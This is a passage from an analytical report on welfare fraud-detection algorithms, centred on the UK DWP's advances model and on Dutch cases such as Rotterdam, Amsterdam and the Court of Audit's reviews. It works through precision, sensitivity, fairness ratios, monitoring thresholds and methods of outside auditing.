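The choice matters a great deal. With its stricter threshold, the invented office flags about 2% of claims. Suppose it checks 500 flagged claims and finds 145 wrong, then checks 500 unflagged claims and finds 7 wrong.

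| How the office combines the two samples | Wrong claims in the combined sample | Model's advantage over it |
|---|---|---|
| Half and half, without weights | 15.2% | 1.9 times |
| Weighted to match the real caseload | 2.0% | About 15 times |

Both results come from the same model and the same 1,000 checks, so an office should publish the two refusal rates and the weights along with the ratio.

### How much the model misses

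A model that flagged 1% of requests at random would catch about 1% of the frauds. If it is 2.9 times better than random, it catches 2.9% of them. In general:

sensitivity = share of requests flagged × 2.9

DWP withholds the number of flags, but an upper limit can be calculated from its fairness figures. The model flagged people aged 66 and over 49.24 times as often as people aged 35 to 44. It cannot have flagged more than 100% of those aged 66 and over, so it flagged at most 1 / 49.24, or about 2%, of those aged 35 to 44. The next highest rate, for people aged 55 to 65, was 2.80 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, so it was at most 5.7%. People aged 35 to 44 made the most requests, so those aged 55 to 65 made fewer than half. The model must therefore have flagged fewer than 4% of all requests.

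The model's sensitivity was then below about 12%, if a refusal by staff counts as fraud, as it does in DWP's figures. This limit is approximate because DWP gives no margin of error for the 2.9 figure.

The roughly 7,000 refusals in three years narrow the possibilities further. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, the letter from DWP's most senior official that reported them, also puts the savings at less than £5.0 million, or at most £714 for each refusal. Using the 1.4 million advances paid in 2024/25 as a stand-in for requests scored, each possible precision implies the following:

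| Precision | Flags a year | Share of requests flagged | Sensitivity | Saving per flag, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46,700 | 3.3% | 10% | £36 |
| 10% | 23,300 | 1.7% | 5% | £71 |
| 20% | 11,700 | 0.8% | 2% | £143 |

If 20% of the model's flags were correct, staff would refuse about 7% of randomly chosen requests. That is close to DWP's estimate that fraud and error accounted for at most £60 million of the £800 million it advanced, or 7.5%, so a precision far above 20% would be hard to reconcile with the estimate. The estimate covers money lost after all controls, so the precision could be higher if the control sample included many requests that other controls would have stopped. Still, most of the model's flags were probably wrong, and it probably caught only a small part of the requests staff would have refused.

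The model can still be useful despite a low sensitivity, because DWP has other controls that may stop what it misses. But with so few requests flagged, the figure of 2.9 also implies that staff refused unflagged requests about a third as often as flagged ones. Either the model misses a good deal of fraud, or staff refuse many requests for reasons other than fraud.

### The safeguard is also the yardstick

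DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard" against a wrong flag, but it counts every refusal of a flagged request as a correct flag. When a reviewer wrongly refuses a request, the mistake therefore improves the model's recorded performance. Suppose staff review 100 flagged requests and correctly refuse ten fraudulent ones. If they also refuse five honest people who could not find a document in time, the recorded precision rises from 10% to 15%.

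Hiding the score reduces this problem but does not remove it, because reviewers still see the facts of the claim and may be suspicious of the same facts that raise the score.

Wrong refusals can also make a model look worse than it is. If staff refuse 9% of flagged requests and 3% of unflagged ones, the flagged requests seem three times as likely to be fraudulent. But if mistakes account for two percentage points of each rate, the true rates are 7% and 1%, and the flagged requests are seven times as likely to be fraudulent. DWP could find out whether mistakes make the model look better or worse by having a second team re-examine a few hundred refusals and approvals without seeing the first decision.

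More thorough checks could also improve the fraud estimate, which ranges from £0 to £60 million. Schofield told the committee that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure fraud in advances, and infers the amount from wider statistics. DWP already sends some randomly selected requests to staff, and could measure the fraud directly if it selected enough of them and investigated them more thoroughly.

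### The fairness assessment of July 2025

DWP's fairness assessment covers requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. If someone made several requests, analysts picked one at random. For each group, they calculated the share of requests flagged and the precision of those flags, then divided each figure by the same figure for the largest comparable group. DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25. This is the four-fifths rule, a convention that other UK departments also use.

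DWP could test only age among the characteristics it counted as legally protected. It uses answers to its optional equality questions only if at least 70% of people responded, and too few of the flagged claimants had. It also compared nationalities, single and couple claims, and people who had and had not reported an illness. The Equality Act 2010 includes nationality in its definition of race, which is a protected characteristic, but DWP maintains that nationality is not one.

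| Group | Compared with | Ratio of flag rates | Ratio of precision | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 24 | 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| 25 to 34 | 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| 45 to 54 | 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| 55 to 65 | 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| 66 and over | 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couple claims | Single claims | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
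| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The last column is not in DWP's tables. Multiplying the two ratios shows how often people in a group were both flagged and refused, relative to the comparison group:

(flagged / all requests) × (refused / flagged) = flagged and refused / all requests

The model flagged people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44, but staff refused them after a flag at only 1.62 times the rate. The difference consists of people whom the model flagged and staff then approved. How common these wrong flags were also depends on *P*, the precision in the comparison group, which DWP does not publish:

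ratio of wrong flags = ratio of flag rates × (1 − ratio of precision × P) / (1 − P)

People aged 55 to 65 were wrongly flagged 2.9 times as often as those aged 35 to 44 if *P* is 10%, and 3.1 times as often if *P* is 20%. For non-UK nationals, the ratio is about 2.3 in both cases. These ratios compare false positive shares, the measure Amsterdam chose.

DWP urges caution about the results for people aged 66 and over because they made up only 0.1% of the data. The exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is statistically significant and too large to ignore.

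DWP tested whether the two ratios moved in the same direction. If the model flags a group more often and those flags are also right more often, DWP considers that a good outcome. Checking only the direction can miss the least accurate flags. Couple claims passed because both of their ratios were below 1, even though a flag on a couple was only about a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person, which is far outside DWP's band. People aged 45 to 54 failed, although their precision ratio of 0.86 was inside the band.

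Flags on non-UK nationals were right about as often as flags on UK nationals, but honest non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as honest UK nationals to face a check. The section on Amsterdam describes the same conflict between measures.

### DWP's explanation

Members of Parliament questioned DWP about these results at a Public Accounts Committee hearing in December 2025 (*Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25*, 2025). Neil Couling, the director general responsible for fraud, said the model flags pensioners because they cannot normally get Universal Credit, though they may qualify through a younger partner. The model also flags people from abroad, some of whom live in the UK and are entitled to claim.

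Sarah Olney, an MP on the committee, objected that the problem started at age 45. Couling answered that pensioners may have much younger partners. The low precision for couple claims fits his explanation, since legitimate mixed-age couples would produce many wrong flags, but the model flagged couple claims slightly less often than single ones. DWP could settle the question by publishing separate figures for older single people and older couples. If Couling is right, a fixed rule checking the partner's age might solve much of the problem without retraining the model.

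Couling also argued that fraudsters pretend to belong to particular groups, for example by claiming to be disabled, so a model that finds them will appear to target those groups. This could explain why a group has more flags, but not why flags on people aged 55 to 65 were right little more than half as often, because catching impostors would raise the share of that group's flags that were right. DWP has since renamed the exercise an "effectiveness" assessment. Couling thinks commentators misunderstood the old name, but a model can be effective overall while one group receives most of its wrong flags.

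The campaign group Amnesty International told the committee that DWP may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination, while using that limitation to excuse itself from its duties, Trendall reports. The missing data do limit testing, although an internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

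A similar design partly reassured another campaign group, Foxglove. Its *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a three-year investigation of a DWP fraud algorithm that the group does not name. Foxglove learned that caseworkers saw no scores and received a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases, and it concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of their reviews. That may be true, but an algorithm used to select cases for review still affects who has to go through one. NAO notes that the groups the advances model over-refers are more likely to have to find extra evidence.

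### Whether the model is worth its cost

The model's savings are small. Schofield told the committee that it was one minor control among many and part of what he called a "test and learn" approach. DWP has not said how much the model cost to build and run, and did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked whether the savings exceeded that cost. For the model to save money overall, the saving per flag in the earlier table must exceed the cost per flag of reviews, control cases and development. This comparison does not include any harm to claimants.

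DWP also credits the model with helping to more than halve fraud in advances. But DWP's estimate of that fraud had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million in 2021/22, before the date the NAO gives for the start of the model's use. Schofield's letter attributes far more of the reduction to the other controls than to the model.

Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, argues that such limited gains raise doubts about whether the tool is proportionate. DWP replies that the burden is small because the median delay is one day, the same as for other fraud controls. That figure leaves out people whom staff wrongly refused. DWP could answer the criticism better by publishing the delays for the slowest 10% of cases.

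Outsiders cannot do the full calculation because DWP withholds 17 fields from the public record, including the model's design, its data and how often DWP uses the model.

### Did retraining help?

DWP promised in July 2025 to retrain the model and measure the effect on the age and nationality gaps. In December 2025, Couling told the committee that the work was ongoing. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July 2026 and published by Parliament on 3 September, concerns the model's effectiveness assessment. The 2024/25 ratios describe the model before this retraining and should not be read as its current performance.

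Retraining is more likely to close the age gap than the nationality gap. Staff approved an unusually large share of the flagged requests from people aged 55 to 65. If DWP adds those approvals to the training data, the retrained model can give such requests lower risk scores. But staff refused flagged non-UK nationals about as often as flagged UK nationals, so the new labels would largely confirm the model's previous scores. To narrow the nationality gap, DWP would probably have to change the inputs, the threshold or the outcome the model predicts.

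Parliament has had difficulty getting newer figures. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many referrals were upheld and how the rates differed between groups. The minister Lilian Greenwood replied that DWP does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures he had requested (*Social Security Benefits*, Spencer and Greenwood, 2026). Her statement about referrals may be literally correct, since the advances model sends requests to staff for a payment decision rather than a fraud investigation.

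### A larger live test

DWP is testing a model to choose existing Universal Credit claims for Targeted Case Review, in which staff recheck whether a claim is correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November 2026 that staff would make all decisions and that researchers had warned of possible disadvantages for some claimants.

A model for claim reviews could affect many more people than the advances model. Staff reviewed about 900,000 claims in a year, according to Schofield's evidence at the hearing. The model would also need to beat the rate at which staff already find incorrect claims. The NAO reports that staff found 20% of reviewed claims to be incorrect in 2024/25, below the 24% DWP expected. By December 2025 the rate had risen to about 28%, according to Couling.

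The rise shows why a live test needs a control group from the same period. A model that found errors in 25% of claims would look better than the existing method at its 2024/25 rate but worse than the same method at its later rate. DWP could assign reviews at random to the model or to the existing method. About 1,100 reviews by each method would give it an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, and its staff complete that many in less than a day. Comparisons between small groups would take longer, but DWP does enough reviews to make most of them feasible.

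### A monitoring routine

#### Drift

A model becomes less accurate as claimants, rules and fraud change, a process called drift. The easiest warning sign to monitor is a change in the number of flags, because the office doesn't have to wait for outcomes. The hypothetical office expects 2,070 flags per 100,000 claims, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than about 90, so a count of 2,300 would mean that something has changed.

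The office should also count missing values and zeros in each field every week. These counts could have exposed the fault in Allegheny County, where the system read some family facts as zero. The office should watch for new kinds of claimant too. Some of the people over 65 in DWP's data had moved to Universal Credit from tax credits, an older benefit. If the training data contained few such people, that could be one reason the model flagged them so often.

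A model can get worse at finding fraud without any change in the number of flags. A new type of fraud that looks like an ordinary claim raises no flags, and an office that always flags its top 500 cases will have the same number however well the model works.

#### Misses

The number of unflagged cases that an office has to check at random depends on the expected miss rate *m*, here the share of unflagged cases that are wrong, and on the margin of error *e* that it will accept:

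checks needed = 1.96² × m × (1 − m) / e²

For a miss rate of 2% and a margin of one percentage point, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.0001, or about 750 cases. The office would expect to find about 15 wrong cases among them.

| Margin around a 2% miss rate | Random checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 750 |
| 0.5 points | 3,000 |
| 0.2 points | 18,800 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the caseload, so 750 checks are as informative for a ministry as for a city. But a margin of one percentage point can cover many cases. Among 1.4 million requests, a miss rate between 1% and 3% means 14,000 to 42,000 misses.

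An office can spread 750 checks over a year at about 63 a month. A single month will usually produce only one or two wrong cases, so the office should not react to monthly results. Even a full year's sample has about a 60% chance of revealing that the miss rate has doubled from 2% to 4% since the year before. An office that needs to detect such a change sooner has to check more cases.

The checks must also be thorough enough to find what an ordinary review would miss. To measure how much is wrongly paid, the office should sample cases that no other control has stopped.

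#### Gaps between groups

For each group, the office should record how many people the model flagged, and how many of them staff then approved and refused. The share of each group that was flagged but then approved shows which groups are wrongly flagged most often. The office should set a separate limit for each ratio, because DWP's couple claims passed a test that checked only the direction of the difference between groups. It should also publish the counts behind each ratio.

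#### Quality of review

The blind rechecks and planted cases described earlier should continue while the model is in use. DWP should also record which appeals come from flagged requests. It has no separate appeal route for these requests and does not need one. A marker in the case record, hidden from the reviewer, would let DWP count how many refusals of flagged requests are overturned.

#### Retraining and stopping

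According to its public record, DWP retrains the model after "a significant reduction in performance" or if a fairness assessment identifies disparities. The record gives no numerical limits, so the people who run the model can wait until they see a bad result to decide whether it warrants retraining. An office should write down such limits before launch and name the person who must act on them.

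The cost rule provides one of these limits. With the costs assumed earlier for the invented office, the average review does more harm than good if fewer than 15% of flags are right. As its precision is now 29% and its miss rate 1.4%, the office might adopt limits like these:

| What the office finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| More than 90 flags above or below the expected 2,070, in two periods running | Looks for the cause before changing the threshold |
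| Precision below 22% | Retrains the model |
| Precision below 15% | Stops sending flags to reviewers |
| 20 or more wrong claims in 750 random checks | Investigates what the model is missing |
| One group wrongly flagged more than 1.25 times as often as another, beyond the margin of error | Finds the cause and corrects it by a fixed date |
| The same ratio above 2 | Stops sending flags to reviewers until it is corrected |
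| More than 10% of rechecked refusals wrong | Requires a second reviewer for every refusal |

Only the 15% limit comes from the cost rule. The other limits are judgements, and an office where mistakes do more damage should set stricter ones. Under the sixth row, DWP would have had to suspend the advances model in July 2025 instead of leaving it in use while retraining it.

Frequent checking also causes false alarms. If an office runs five independent tests a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has about a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The office should therefore stop the model only after a large or repeated change.

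A retrained model needs testing again before release. The office can run it alongside the old one on the same claims, without acting on its flags, and compare the group ratios. The office should include the control cases in the training data, weighted to reflect the real caseload, because otherwise the new model learns only from people the old one flagged.

An office can stop using a model more easily if it has already decided what will replace it. DWP previously required everyone to attend an appointment, and returning to that process would delay far more honest people than the model does. An office could instead use fixed eligibility checks and a larger random sample, which would also give it new data for deciding whether to switch the model back on.

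## Outside audits and public records

DWP decides which figures about its advances model to publish. Anyone who doubts them has to ask DWP for more, and DWP may refuse. To check a claim independently, an outsider needs access to something the agency holds, and the kind of access depends on the claim.

| What the outsider gets | What it allows | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as input lists and internal evaluations | Seeing which facts the model uses and what the agency tested | Whether staff work as the documents describe |
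| The code that built the model | Seeing how developers trained the model and whether they wrote a bias test | Whether anyone ran that test |
| The trained model | Scoring invented people and changing one fact at a time | Whether people with high scores had done anything wrong |
| Outcome totals for each group | Calculating precision and false positive rates | Mistakes in the labels |
| Staff and their work records | Finding out how reviewers use the flags | Anything that nobody recorded or will talk about |

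If an agency claims that its model wrongly flags honest men and honest women equally often, an outsider could check the claim with the four counts used for Amsterdam's model, given separately for each sex. The code would not help, because it contains no outcomes. To check whether the model raises a person's score for being a woman, the outsider would need the trained model but not the outcomes.

### The Dutch algorithm register

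In 2022, the Netherlands launched a public register where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025 and 1,000 by that September, according to a letter to parliament from the interior ministry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025)). The ministry decided not to make registration a legal duty for the time being. Instead, departments promised to enter all their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025 and made separate plans for other algorithms that affect people.

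The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) provides the best evidence of how many algorithms are missing from the Dutch register. The court asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Only 5%, or about 22, were in the register. Of the 433 systems, 167 were experiments, which may not belong there yet. Excluding experiments, the register covered at most about 8% of the systems. The organisations also said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of their systems.

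The court warned that organisations have an incentive to class their systems as low-risk, because the AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk ones. In February 2025 only 25 of about 700 entries were labelled high-risk, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Democratische beheersing van algoritmes en AI*. The authority linked the low number to doubts about which algorithms count as AI.

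A register entry can also be legally correct without a high-risk label. The AI Act does not list ordinary tax selection as high-risk, so searching the register only for high-risk systems will miss the tools used to select tax returns for checks. The Dutch finance ministry (Ministerie van Financiën) reported that the Tax Administration had no high-risk AI systems and 84 other algorithms with an impact on people. The data protection authority counted more than 100 selection tools at the same administration, although one register entry may cover several tools.

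Agencies can leave an algorithm out of the register if an exemption applies. They must be able to justify this, according to the Directoraat-Generaal Digitalisering en Overheidsorganisatie (2025), the interior ministry's digital directorate, but people can hardly challenge a missing entry for a system they have never heard of. In June 2026 the ministry acknowledged that public bodies also find it hard to tell risk selection from other kinds of selection, so some tools may go unnoticed (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, 2026). The ministry had asked the government's internal auditors in 2025 to test how complete and accurate the register is.

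An entry can also omit what a reader most needs, as DWP's public record of its advances model does in the UK. Whatever an entry contains is the agency's own account, and such an account can become an official finding. In its letter of June 2026, the ministry stated that meaningful human involvement always comes between risk selection and a decision at the agencies studied. The evidence was what staff had told Drouen and colleagues in the interviews described earlier.

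### What the Dutch audit office found

An audit office can look beyond an agency's own description of its algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit drew up a set of basic requirements for algorithms in 2021, because the government had none, and then tested nine algorithms against them. It chose algorithms in current use, looking for a large impact on people or businesses, a high risk of irresponsible use, and a range of policy areas and types (Netherlands Court of Audit, *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Three met every requirement (Netherlands Court of Audit, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements*, 2022).

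| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Decides whether someone is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Met all requirements |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Checks whether benefit payments are in order | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
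| Migration directorate | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Outsourced without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Identity data office | Assesses passport photographs | Could not verify the results itself; no privacy assessment |
| Enterprise agency | Helps decide on COVID-19 support for businesses | Weak IT controls |
| Tax Administration's benefits department | Helps award housing benefit | Weak IT controls |
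| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses state pension applications | Weak IT controls |

Most of the failures were administrative rather than statistical. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The court looked for risky algorithms, so three out of nine is not an estimate for the government as a whole.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised to act, but the court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. The police kept their forecasting system, and *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) lists it as still in use in 2023. The court did not think switching algorithms off was always the answer. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received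 fewer warnings of possible misuse.

In May 2026 the court (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported on another police system, iTrechter. Cameras read the number plates of passing cars, and iTrechter flags cars that fit a profile of criminal behaviour. Officers then decide which ones to stop. The court's report, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, describes a test of how well the police controlled 48 risks in management, data and model, privacy and IT. They controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor must approve each profile, and the police may use it for at most a year.

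The motorway team that the court studied did not record how many of its flags officers had followed up or how many of those had produced a result, so nobody could calculate the precision. The police had also skipped a privacy assessment that the law requires. The court later told parliament, in Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), that about half the profiles it examined lacked an explicit explanation of why the personal data were necessary. The police justified the characteristics they used with objective information, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, but they had taken no measures against indirect discrimination.

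As the iTrechter audit shows, the main limit of this method is that the court checks whether an organisation manages its risks but doesn't measure how often the algorithm is right. An agency can have a clear purpose, good access controls and an approval procedure for a model whose flags are mostly wrong. An auditor has to check a sample of flags to find that out, as was done with Robodebt's debts.

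Local governments face much less scrutiny, even though Dutch cities administer welfare benefits. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found that fewer than one in ten local audit offices had examined algorithms in the previous five years. More than half of the 35 offices it asked felt competent to do so, but many have the resources for only one or two investigations a year in total. The authority wants a legal duty to audit risky algorithms, including those that do not count as AI.

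### Rotterdam: testing the model itself

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk, and each year it investigated, on average, about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. Some investigations involved only documents, while in others inspectors went into people's homes. The Pulitzer Center reported that Accenture, the consultancy that helped build the model, had promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", and that a city alderman said there was "no bias in both the input and output".

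Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years getting the material to test these claims. The city first released the code, the list of 315 inputs and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but the file used to display the charts turned out to contain the data, without names or postcodes. The city never released the labels, which recorded whether an investigation had found a violation.

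In the city's own evaluation, the model was 50% better than random selection. Random checks had found a violation, deliberate or not, in about 21% of cases. If the model found one and a half times as many, 1,000 investigations would uncover about 315 violations instead of 210, and the other 685 or so people investigated would have done nothing wrong. An AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance chart called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh if the 50% figure is right, but 105 more cases is a small gain for a system that uses 315 facts about each person.

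The training data also included too few young people, which the city could have found by counting. Age had by far the most influence on the score, and younger people got higher scores, but the data included only 52 people under 27. A representative set of the same size would have had about 880.

With the trained model, the reporters could test single characteristics. They made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. They counted a score as high if it reached the cutoff for the top 10% of scores in the original data. About 11.3% of the "women" and 9.0% of the "men" had high scores, so being recorded as a woman made a high score 1.25 times as likely. When the reporters changed all the language inputs together, people recorded as having poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to get a high score as people recorded as having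 good Dutch.

This test separates the effect of a characteristic from the effects of other traits that tend to go with it. In the real data, parents were 1.7 times as common among the high scores as in the data overall. When the reporters gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share of high scores rose to only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the parents' extra risk therefore came from other inputs, such as their relationship history. Combining characteristics had a much larger effect. A migrant mother's profile was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man's. *Rotterdam Risk Scores*, a website built on the released model, lets the public explore the scores too.

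None of this shows whether the higher scores were justified. If people with poor Dutch made more mistakes on their forms, a model that predicts mistakes would give them higher scores. The reporters would have needed the labels to compare wrong flags between groups, and even the labels would have been unreliable, because some past investigations had started from anonymous tips or had targeted particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Changing one fact for everybody can also create unrealistic people, such as a parent over 60 with a small child.

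Rotterdam accepted the general findings and said its own tests had pointed the same way. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and it concluded that the language inputs were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It was working on a new model but would not share the details. The code for the old model contained a script to check whether it flagged people of a certain sex, age, district or relationship status too often, but the city confirmed that nobody had used the script. The city's own tests may have looked only at the inputs, or may have been done later.

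A table by Van Schie and colleagues lists the system as out of service in 2021, although their text credits the journalists with ending it in 2023. By 2021, outside auditors had found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of the data could produce biased results, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. After the city stopped using the model, the journalists provided the first detailed evidence of how it treated different people.

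In another Dutch case, reporters' questions had a more direct effect. The employment agency had given municipalities a fraud scorecard more than two decades earlier and withdrew it nationally in 2020. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* found that some municipalities were still using software with the same scoring formula. After reporters contacted them, four said they would stop. The national withdrawal had not ended the formula's use because nobody had checked for copies of it in other software.

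### Secrecy and missing tests

Agencies keep models secret to prevent gaming, as discussed earlier, but also because the training data describe real people or because a supplier owns the code. Privacy is a good reason to withhold individual records, but neither privacy nor the risk of gaming is a good reason to withhold group totals. Knowing that a model wrongly flagged 9% of parents and 6% of other people would not help anyone cheat.

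Secrecy also prevents outsiders from knowing whether an agency has tested its model for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code designed to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often. CNAF, the French agency that pays family benefits, confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Neither agency therefore had the evidence to say that its model treated people fairly, though the lack of testing does not prove that either model discriminated unlawfully.

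The Dutch interior ministry conceded in a letter of June 2026 that bias testing of risk selection is not yet a regular part of agencies' work, and that agencies want to know when they may use sensitive data for it. A national planning agency and the Dutch standards institute are developing methods, but agencies can already compare age groups, or men and women. An agency should at least publish when it last tested the model, which groups it compared and the counts for each. If it publishes no test, people should assume it has not done one.

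### Remote testing

Privacy law need not prevent outsiders from testing a model on real outcomes. In remote testing, the agency runs the outsider's code and returns only totals, as Amsterdam did for Lighthouse Reports. The city returned tables of right and wrong flags for eight characteristics. The tables covered the original and reweighted models on three datasets: the training and test data, the trial on past applications, and the live pilot. The work took eight months. Rotterdam could have used the same method to answer the question about wrong flags without releasing any labels.

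Outsiders have to trust the agency's totals, which is the weakness of this approach. Lighthouse Reports could not rule out that Amsterdam had altered figures, though it saw no sign of this and most figures matched the city's internal reports. The city also could not recreate its original split between training and test data, so some training cases may have ended up in the new test set and made the model look more accurate.

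Some precautions would make remote testing more reliable:

- **Check that the tables agree.** If the table by sex shows 900 flagged people and the table by nationality shows 870, either 30 people have no recorded nationality or someone has made a mistake. This catches careless errors but not careful fabrication.
- **Fix the data in advance.** The agency saves the model and the data before it sees the test, and publishes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes. An auditor can later confirm that the agency used the same files.
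- **Let a third party run the test.** An audit office or national statistics office that may lawfully hold the records can do the work itself, so that the outsider does not have to rely on the agency.

Totals can still expose individuals. If one table shows 12 flagged people in a small district and another shows 11 flagged people there without children, anyone who knows of a flagged parent there can identify the twelfth person. The agency therefore has to suppress small counts, which makes it harder to test small groups. The outsider must also request each combination of characteristics, such as migrant women, and may have to go back to the agency for each follow-up question.
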